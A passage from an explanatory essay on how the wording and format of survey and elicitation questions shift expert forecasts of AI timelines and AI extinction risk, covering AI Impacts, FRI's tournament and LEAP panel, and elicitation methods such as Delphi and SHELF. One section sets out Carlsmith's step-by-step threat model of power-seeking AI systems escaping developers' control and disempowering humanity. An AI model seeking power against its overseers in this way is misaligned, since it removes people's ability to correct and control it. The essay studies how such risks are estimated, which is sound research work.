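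The HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. Respondents may have given later dates for FAOL because they were allowing for wars, pandemics or other disasters that could stop research. We can work out how likely such a disaster would have to be. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between these points gives about 30% by 2037. Since HLMI implies FAOL,

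chance of FAOL by 2037 ≥ chance of no disruption × 30%

The respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, so the chance of no disruption could be at most about one third. They would have to put the chance of a disaster that halts science within 14 years at about two thirds or more. If AI researchers believed this, it would be the survey's most startling result. The missing clause may explain a few years of the gap, but it can't plausibly explain most of it.

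A second difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and to say when that would happen. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace judges until 2120 can't consistently answer 2050 for FAOL. The HLMI question did not require anyone to name the hardest task, so respondents could easily have overlooked it.

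This explanation is plausible, and it would mean the FAOL respondents had thought harder about what "every" includes. An experiment could test it by giving half of the FAOL group the question without the occupations and asking half of the HLMI group to first name the hardest task they could think of. If the order of the questions is responsible, these changes should bring the two groups' dates much closer together.

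People may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. "Full automation of labour" sounds like an event in the economy, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of machines. If respondents dated the spread of machines for the first and their invention for the second, the gap would be the time they expect the spread to take. But then they would be predicting that employers will keep paying more for worse work for 56 to 104 years after the machines are invented. Laws and customs might protect some jobs for that long, but probably not the job of AI researcher, since AI companies would be among the first to use such machines.

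Finally, respondents may have understood "task" narrowly. The survey's list of specific tasks included folding laundry, transcribing speech and playing Atari games, all of which have a clear beginning and end. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of managing each task within ten years, except for six of the 39. Someone who thinks of tasks this way might expect machines to master "every task" fairly soon but doubt that they can take responsibility for a hospital ward or spend five years on a research programme. This would also explain why respondents expected HLMI before the automation of AI researchers.

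Another version of this explanation is that people took "tasks" to be mental and "occupations" to include physical work. This is less convincing because the list of tasks includes installing wiring in a house and running a five-kilometre race as a two-legged robot. But each respondent saw only four of the tasks, and many may not have seen a physical one. Since AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random, someone with the data could check whether people who got the harder ones gave later dates for HLMI. If they did, the examples influenced what people understood by "every task".

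The narrow reading and the questions about occupations probably explain more than the other two, and the first two may have acted together. But under the narrow reading, people would have to believe that machines will need decades to go from doing every part of a job to doing the whole job.

The choice between the two dates affects how sceptical a forecast looks. Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 looks ordinary among researchers when compared with the FAOL answers, which reach 10% in 2037, but very sceptical when compared with the HLMI answers, which reach 10% in 2027. Neither comparison is exact, since Davidson asked only about cognitive tasks. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski finds that people have reported the HLMI dates far more widely than the FAOL dates, and a reader who sees only the HLMI dates won't know about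 the other comparison.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its timeline questions. It asked half of the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI (the *fixed-probabilities* version). It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years (the *fixed-years* version). Each respondent got the same version throughout the survey.

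Both versions of the question ask for three points on the same curve, so they should give the same curve. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years away (about 2040), and the fixed-years group's answers put it at 34 (about 2057). The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

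Here the definition of HLMI was the same for everyone, so different ideas of what a "task" is can't explain the difference. Asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% may imply that it will get there. A respondent with serious doubts can express them more easily in the fixed-years version, by giving a low probability for every date. The choice of dates may also matter, because someone with no firm opinion might treat 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint about which answers are reasonable, and give the nearest one a low probability. A survey could test this by offering some people 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If their 50% date was earlier than the other group's, they were responding partly to the list.

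The fixed-years version usually doesn't ask about anything beyond 50 years, so when a respondent's curve reaches 50% at 93 years, that date comes from the shape of the gamma curve and not from an answer. This is a good reason to treat the FAOL dates as very rough.

People who give distant dates often seem to choose round numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, lists the median answers for FAOL as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. These figures double at each step, and they look more like the respondents' way of saying "a long time" than the results of an economic model.

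AI Impacts tried a third approach, asking researchers about their own area of AI rather than HLMI. Researchers estimated how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and AI Impacts extended that rate into the future. If an area had made 40% of the necessary progress in 10 years, for example, the remaining 60% would take another 15 years. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

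That result only weakly supports the earlier dates. The calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, although 60% of the researchers said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. Correcting for this would give an even earlier date. On the other hand, HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level, and some kinds of work may not belong to any area of AI research. When researchers answered the question about every task, they may also have been thinking of narrow achievements such as "human level" in speech recognition or computer vision. If so, the two results agree because both leave out the same difficulties.

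The surveys are better for detecting shifts in researchers' expectations than for finding the right date, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities version, both changes were too large to attribute to chance. Even the longer of the two HLMI estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

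But the wording can affect whether researchers seem to have become more or less optimistic about the speed of AI. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

### Inconsistent groups and inconsistent people

The contradictory answers came from different groups of AI researchers, so they don't show that individual researchers contradict themselves. No respondent in 2023 answered both the fixed-years and the fixed-probabilities version, and AI Impacts put the HLMI and FAOL questions to different people.

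The wording must have changed at least some people's answers, because otherwise two large random groups would have given nearly the same date. The results don't show how many people were affected. Everyone's answer might have shifted by a moderate amount, or a minority's might have shifted by a century. The results also don't show what people would do if they saw both questions side by side. They might well notice the problem and correct it.

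We should also expect people to change their answers when the wording stays the same. The political scientist Philip Converse studied a group of Americans who answered the same questions about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side from one interview to the next. If they had tossed a coin each time, 10 in 20 would have. Converse concluded that many of them had no real opinion. Christopher Achen later argued that vague questions caused much of the instability. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people put together an answer from whatever comes to mind, rather than recalling an opinion they already hold.

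Zaller and Feldman's account could well apply to AI researchers. When AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose the highest option, for people with a particular interest in the subject. Many of the others may have first worked out an answer during the survey. If so, the occupations or dates on the screen would have strongly influenced what came to mind.

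Ordinary instability in people's answers can't explain the gaps by itself, because it averages out. Suppose each person's answer is typically 20 years off, in either direction, from what they would say on an average day. In a group of 800 people, the average would be off by only about 0.7 years (20 divided by the square root of 800). The 17-year gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions is far larger, and it has gone in the same direction in every survey. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the effect of the wording.

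Testing whether individuals are inconsistent would require surveying the same people twice, a few weeks apart so that they don't just repeat their earlier answers. One group would get the fixed-probabilities version both times, to measure how much answers change even when the wording doesn't. Another group would get that version first and the fixed-years version second. If answers in the first group moved by 8 years in either direction, while most people in the second group gave dates 15 years later the second time, the wording would account for most of the second group's change.

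The organisers could then show respondents their two answers and ask them to choose one. Some would probably correct one of them. Others might stick to both, as some people did with Ellsberg's urns. A researcher who insists on 2045 for every task and 2110 for every occupation would have to explain what an occupation involves besides tasks, and that explanation would be more useful than either date for designing the next survey.

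### Wording the extinction question

Answers about extinction depend much less on wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It also asked all respondents how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of five outcomes.

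| Question | Respondents | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control AI systems | 661 | 51% |
| AI causes it within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| HLMI has extremely bad effects, assuming that it exists at some point | 2,704 | 38% |

The median was 5% for three of these questions and 10% for the fourth. So the wording changed the median by at most a factor of two, and AI Impacts reasonably claims that the finding of a median of at least 5% doesn't depend on any one version of the question.

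The answers are still slightly inconsistent. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet 51% of respondents asked about the specific case gave it at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. This could be due to who happened to get which question, since a difference that large between groups of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Or mentioning a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Answers to the 100-year version were lower than answers to the version without a time limit, as they should be.

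When people answer in round numbers, the median can also exaggerate a change in opinion. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But 47% of people had already answered at least 10% in 2023. If only another 3% or so had done the same, the median would have jumped from 5% to 10%, because few people choose a number in between. The share of people above a stated level is a better measure of how much opinion has changed.

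Agreement between the versions doesn't show that the probabilities are right, because all four questions required answers as percentages. People may give very different answers about small risks when they have to state odds instead.

### Rules for wording a question

The survey results suggest several rules for anyone who wants to ask experts about AI timelines.

- Describe the event in full and don't rely on a word such as "task" to explain it. Say whether it includes physical work, long projects and responsibility for other people. If it is about what machines could do and not how many people use them, put that in the question itself as well as in the instructions.
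- Give every version the same assumptions and the same questions beforehand. AI Impacts can't tell how much of the HLMI–FAOL gap comes from the definitions, because the disruption clause and the questions about occupations differed too.
- Ask separately whether the event will ever happen. Then ask for dates on the assumption that it will. A person who says there is a 30% chance of "never" shouldn't end up on a curve that approaches 100%.
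- Ask some people for years and others for probabilities, and publish both results. An average of 17 and 34 years hides the most useful thing the survey found out about its own precision. The dates in the question should also reach far enough for respondents to give a 50% date themselves.
- Test the question on people who think aloud as they answer. AI Impacts does this, and the gap appeared anyway, so it is also worth giving a few people both versions and asking them to explain any difference.
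- Keep the old wording when repeating a survey, even if it is flawed. A better question can go to a random part of the sample, which shows how much of any change comes from the new wording.

A question that follows the first of these rules might be: "By the end of 2047, will it be possible to build machines that can do every paid occupation that exists today, including its physical work and long-term responsibilities, at least as well as a typical worker and at a lower total cost, whether or not any employer uses them?" Experts will still disagree about the answer, but fewer of them will disagree about what the question means than if they were asked "When will we have AGI?"

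## Small probabilities, chains of conditions and questions about a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to get more accurate forecasts from people, has asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

### Percentages and odds

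FRI ran the survey alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters* (people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments) forecast and debated long-run risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. For comparison, FRI asked some of the same questions of 912 college graduates, whom Williams describes as largely from the UK and US.

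| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, in percent | Public, as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The last column comes from a follow-up survey described in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, FRI's 2023 report on the tournament. FRI showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as "1-in-X".

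The two medians for extinction differ by a factor of 750,000. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government that compared the cost of a safety measure with the expected number of lives saved could reach opposite decisions depending on which median it used, even though the same people gave both answers.

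The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we don't know how much each contributed. FRI could find out by dividing people into four groups. Two would answer in percent and two as "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see the examples. The examples could also be written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning.

There is already some evidence that the examples matter. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, describes a further test in which FRI removed the least likely examples. Several people then chose the least likely one left. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", in which case FRI's choice of examples mostly determined the number they gave.

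The 5% could be just as uninformative, because people who think something is very unlikely tend to look for a small whole number on a percentage scale, and 1, 2 and 5 are the obvious ones. Karger suspects that many people don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she was an optimist about AI but put the chance that it causes extinction at about 15%.

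The odds answer isn't obviously better. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which would suggest about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction in any 77-year period. Humans are unusually numerous and widespread, so this is a poor reference class. But someone who says 1 in 15 million has to explain why our risk is more than a thousand times lower, even though we have nuclear weapons.

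People may be better at comparing risks than at estimating their absolute size. The estimate for AI extinction was 40% of the estimate for extinction from any cause in the percentage survey and 50% in the odds survey, although both estimates were far lower in the odds survey. This is only weak evidence, since people who gave nearly the same tiny number for every risk would also produce a similar ratio.

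FRI had not tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. The effect is probably smaller for them, because many of the experts already had a considered view and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change a forecast by a factor of 750. Until somebody runs that test, anyone who cites a median of 5% from AI researchers should mention that the researchers were asked for a percentage.

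More generally, Morris (2023) says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with FRI, that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if its probability were zero, but give it too much weight when someone asks them to think about it. So asking for a probability may itself raise the answer. Some advocates of precaution conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, replies that people probably say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% more often than the reverse, because we so rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%.

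A very small number can also be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 15 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, about 150 times the argument's own figure. So a forecaster can't defend 1 in 15 million without being extremely sure of the reasoning. Ord and colleagues used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case.

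The format also affects people who read the result. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 since 700 is the larger number. Respondents who have to supply X could make the same mistake. A fixed denominator avoids it. With a denominator of one million, 5% becomes 50,000 and 1 in 15 million becomes about 0.07. The paper also recommends giving a statistic in more than one format.

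An interviewer can combine these ideas by first asking for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower figure, as Pinsent suggests. The interviewer can then restate the answer in other terms and let the person change it: "You said 2%. That is 20,000 in a million, or 6,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Is that what you meant?" Someone who still says 2% has at least considered how large it is.

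Researchers can find out which format works best by testing several on rare events whose frequency is known. Karger's example is asking people how likely someone is to die from lightning or a falling fridge. FRI had begun a large experiment of this kind, and answers from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts than others. Such experiments could rule out formats that distort people's estimates of even familiar risks, but they can't show whether people have any knowledge of extinction risk.

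### Carlsmith's six steps

Dividing a remote event into steps that are easier to judge can also help people estimate its probability. The best-known example for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last two columns below change the probabilities of the first five steps by ten percentage points.

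| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than to build unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
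| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **12%** | **2%** |

Ten percentage points is a small disagreement about a question like "how hard is it to build safe AI?", and few people could say why they chose 40% and not 50%. But when a forecaster leans the same way at every step, the differences multiply. Raising one step from 40% to 50% increases the final probability by a quarter, and the table includes two such changes. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% in 2022.

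### Do chains push estimates down?

Critics say that a chain of conditions makes an estimate too low as well as unstable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example was a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is clearly stronger than people thought, and should get more than 50% for the fourth.

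Forgetting this adjustment can have a large effect. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and both depend on whether AI systems are hard to control. If they are hard to control, each step has a 90% chance, and if they are easy to control, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely should give the first step 50%. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step then has an 82% chance, and the chance of both is 41%. A forecaster who gave the second step 50% as well would get only 25%.

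Carlsmith defined each step as conditional on the earlier ones, so his method doesn't contain this error. People who assign probabilities to such a chain may still make it, because it is hard to imagine having learned that several surprising things are true.

Caution adds to the problem, because many people hesitate to say 98% about anything to do with future AI, and 80% sounds more modest. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, and 20 steps to 1%, so anyone who wants a low number can get one by adding steps.

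A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, so his 5% should not be quoted as the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in general.

The same method can produce a high risk if we apply it to survival. Suppose humanity is safe only if researchers learn to control advanced AI, every leading company uses their methods, governments stop reckless developers, nobody steals a dangerous system, and all of this continues to hold. If we give each condition a probability of 80%, the chance of safety is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued along these lines in 2022 that AI can end in disaster in many ways and that avoiding disaster requires several things to go right.

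### Listing causes separately

Dividing an event into alternative causes tends to raise the total probability people give it. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for any other natural cause, which adds up to 73%. Naming a cause reminds people of it, and they don't lower their estimates for the remaining causes enough to compensate.

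Someone who asks separately about extinction from engineered viruses, misused AI, uncontrolled AI and nuclear war and adds up the answers should expect a higher figure than someone who asks about extinction once. The figures may also be inconsistent with each other. Pinsent suggests showing people what their answers imply. For instance, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics implies that 80% of the biological risk is natural, and may want to change one of the numbers when they see this.

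So whether splitting a question raises or lowers the answer depends on how we split it. Another commenter on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo, guesses that dividing the XPT's extinction question into several would make the estimates much lower. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, which means losing 99.99994% of 8 billion. Grilo suspects that many forecasters pictured a loss of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave 800,000 to 80 million survivors. If they were asked first about the death of 10% of humanity, then about 99% if that happens, and so on, they would have to consider how the last survivors die.

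This could well correct a mistake. But whatever has killed 99% of humanity is probably far more dangerous than an ordinary disaster, so a forecaster who doesn't raise the later probabilities accordingly will replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

These problems are a reason to distrust the product of a chain, but chains are still useful for showing disagreements that the product hides. Two people may both put the overall probability at 5%, one because they doubt that anyone will build powerful AI by 2070 and the other because they expect such AI to be easy to control. News of a breakthrough in AI capabilities should alarm the first person but hardly affect the second.

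Some steps may also be settled long before the final outcome. From May 2022 to October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", a method of generating questions meant to find earlier events that would change people's forecasts of later ones. It applied the method to risks from advanced AI.

A forecaster can guard against the distortions by writing down an overall probability before looking at the steps, then working through the chain, and then working through a second chain for the opposite outcome. If the three answers are 15%, 5% and 67%, none of them deserves much confidence. The forecaster should look for the steps that cause the gap and ask of each one, "If I had just learned that all the earlier steps had happened, would I still say 40%?"

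### What share of a panel will say "rapid"?

When nobody can define an event precisely, a survey can ask respondents to predict what a named group of people will later say about it. The organisers can then count the group's answers and reward accurate predictions. FRI did this in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025. LEAP repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

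The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. FRI asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". FRI first reported these figures as the *chances* of rapid and slow progress.

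A forecast of the share of a panel that will choose an outcome is different from the probability of that outcome. Suppose Erin thinks there is a 23% chance that progress by 2030 will be so fast that every panellist chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that none will. If she gives the average of the shares she expects, she answers 23%. Frank is sure that 2030 will be hard to classify and that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". He also answers 23%, but thinks there is no chance that most panellists will choose it.

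Erin might not answer 23%. If she takes the question to mean the single most likely share, she should say 0%. On that reading, raising her probability of very fast progress from 49% to 51% would change her answer from 0% to 100%. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from their answers without knowing how each expert understood the question.

If all the experts gave the average share they expected, 23% can be read as a probability, the chance they assign to a randomly picked panellist choosing "rapid". But FRI did not report it that way, and it still doesn't measure how likely most of the panel is to agree.

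A user of the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem in November 2025, and another, who writes as titotal, took it up with FRI and later published a full explanation. The first user also complained that FRI's summary left out the words "best matching", which matter because a scenario can be the closest of three without describing the world accurately. One of the LEAP report's authors accepted that complaint but initially defended reporting the answers as probabilities, arguing that predictions of other people's answers are an established way to score questions that have no clear resolution. By early December FRI had changed the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

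The same user objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. None of the three scenarios had AI hardly improving after 2025. People shown these options might think that the designers considered little progress unrealistic, and raise their own forecasts.

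The author replied that "best matching" lets people who expect less than the slow scenario choose it anyway, and that every added scenario makes a survey more tiring. Some panellists even thought that the slow scenario had already happened. The reply answers the complaint that sceptics had no option for their view, but not the complaint that the options affect people's thinking. "Best matching" also means that the 28% for "slow" combines panellists who expect AI to stall with panellists who expect robots in kitchens.

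FRI could test the effect by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option, "little change since 2025". If the new option took votes only from "slow", the objection would be weak. If the predicted share for "rapid" also fell, the original list had probably led people to predict faster progress.

### LEAP's forecast for AGI

LEAP asked about AGI differently in its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. Erin and Frank would have given different answers to a question like the first, because the answer is the probability of a majority, not the size of a vote.

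In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree before 2100. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The heading above these results gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", without the condition. The forecast years apply only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100, so we have to multiply the probability for each year by 80% to get an overall probability. A reader who saw only the heading would naturally take it to mean a 50% chance by 2050.

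| Year | Chance that most panellists agree by then, if they ever do before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall 50% date at about 2057, seven or eight years later than the headline.

This multiplication is approximate, because the median of a group's products can differ from the product of its medians. Suppose three panellists give 90%, 80% and 30% for agreement before 2100, and 20%, 50% and 90% for agreement by 2050 if it happens before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own probabilities for agreement by 2050 are 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. FRI has each person's answers and could publish the exact figure.

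Under the panel's definition, an AI system counts as AGI if it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition excludes physical work, such as plumbing and the manual part of surgery, and it allows machines that cost more than people, which AI Impacts' definitions of HLMI and FAOL do not. A footnote to the same results instead describes AGI as outperforming the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone quoting the 2050 date should include the definition used in the question that panellists answered.

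Finally, most panellists might not agree that AGI exists until several years after somebody builds it, or they might agree too early because a system that fails the definition impresses them. FRI has planned the LEAP surveys only through 2028, so there may be no panel in 2050, and current panellists have to imagine what its members would say. The remaining 20% therefore includes futures in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never, and futures in which it arrives but most of the imagined panel doesn't recognise it.

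## Running an expert elicitation, with AI capability thresholds as the case

In an *expert elicitation*, the organisers question a small group of experts, often about ten. They give everyone the same evidence, train them to express uncertainty in numbers, ask for their reasons, and let them revise their answers after seeing other people's. This takes far more of each person's time than the surveys by AI Impacts and LEAP, which send the same questions to hundreds of people and report the answers. Nuclear regulators use expert elicitation to estimate the chance of accidents for which they have little data.

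AI developers and regulators need similar estimates for *capability thresholds*, the levels of AI ability at which they require new safeguards. A developer can test whether a model solves hacking puzzles or answers virology questions. These tests don't measure how many more attacks would succeed if criminals had the model, so someone has to estimate that number.

### Choosing and preparing the experts

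Someone who estimates how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks should understand both AI and security, and few people do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study for the non-profit SaferAI, and nine took part. These nine may well differ from the other 34, since a person who thinks AI makes little difference to hacking has less reason to spend weeks estimating that difference. A panel of nine can't represent a profession, so its organisers should look for people who are likely to disagree and publish how many they approached.

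The experts then get a briefing with an exact description of the scenario, past rates of similar events and reports of real cases. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also give them forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, and have superforecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. In a typical calibration exercise, people answer factual questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answers, then check how many of the ranges do.

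Most people are *overconfident*. In many studies, their 90% ranges contain the true answer only about half the time. Organisers try to reduce this by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that people think about extremes before committing to a number.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. To stop the first speaker from anchoring the rest, experts write down their estimates privately before any discussion.

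*Availability* leads people to overrate events they can easily recall. A researcher who has just investigated an attack that used AI will remember it better than the many attacks that failed or didn't use AI. Including past rates in the briefing helps correct this. But a past rate is also an anchor, and an expert who sees a baseline of 25% may hesitate to answer 60% even with good reasons. Organisers usually accept this risk because they think the baseline is more informative than an arbitrary number.

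Murray and Barrett's group tested whether a reviewer would simply accept the baselines in the briefing. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities and the reasons for them, then sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. Other organisers could copy this test with little effort, although one reviewer's result doesn't show that a panel would catch such errors.

### Delphi

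Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the *Delphi* method at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

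Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end. This narrowing shows that the experts influenced one another, but not that the right answer was between 167 and 360. People may move towards the middle because they heard a better argument or because they don't like being the outlier. Organisers can partly distinguish these two causes by requiring a reason for each change.

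### SHELF

The *Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (SHELF), by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, brings the experts together with a trained facilitator. Suppose the question is how many months a criminal group would need to build a certain tool. In one version of SHELF, each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, such as 2 and 40 months. They then give a median, which the answer is equally likely to be above or below, such as 10 months. Finally, they split each half into two equally likely ranges, perhaps at 6 and 16 months.

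The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers, shows all the curves to the group and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then agrees on a single curve by asking, as O'Hagan and Oakley propose, what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the judgements and hearing the whole discussion. The curve doesn't have to match any one expert's opinion.

SHELF is good at using knowledge that only one person has. If one expert knows that criminals already sell the tool for $200, the group can shift its whole curve, whereas averaging would count that expert's estimate as only one among many. But a confident talker can also shift the curve without knowing anything special, so the result depends a lot on the facilitator.

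### IDEA and its four questions

The *IDEA* protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines Delphi's private estimates with a group discussion. Experts first study the evidence and make an estimate alone. They then compare estimates and reasons as a group, to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, before privately making a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging, so the experts don't have to agree.

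For each quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value is between your lowest and highest?

The fourth question lets experts choose how wide a range to give, instead of requiring a 90% range, which many people make too narrow. The organisers can then stretch or shrink the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert says that between 28% and 40% of attacks would succeed, with a best guess of 32% and 70% confidence in the range. To get a 90% range, the usual method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives about 27% to 42%. This correction is rough because it assumes the range widens in proportion to the confidence level, and it can't help if the expert was overconfident in giving 70%.

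A range makes sense here because the question is about the share of many attacks that succeed. Human extinction can happen only once, so an expert who puts its probability at "2% to 8%" has to explain what the range means.

### Cooke's classical model

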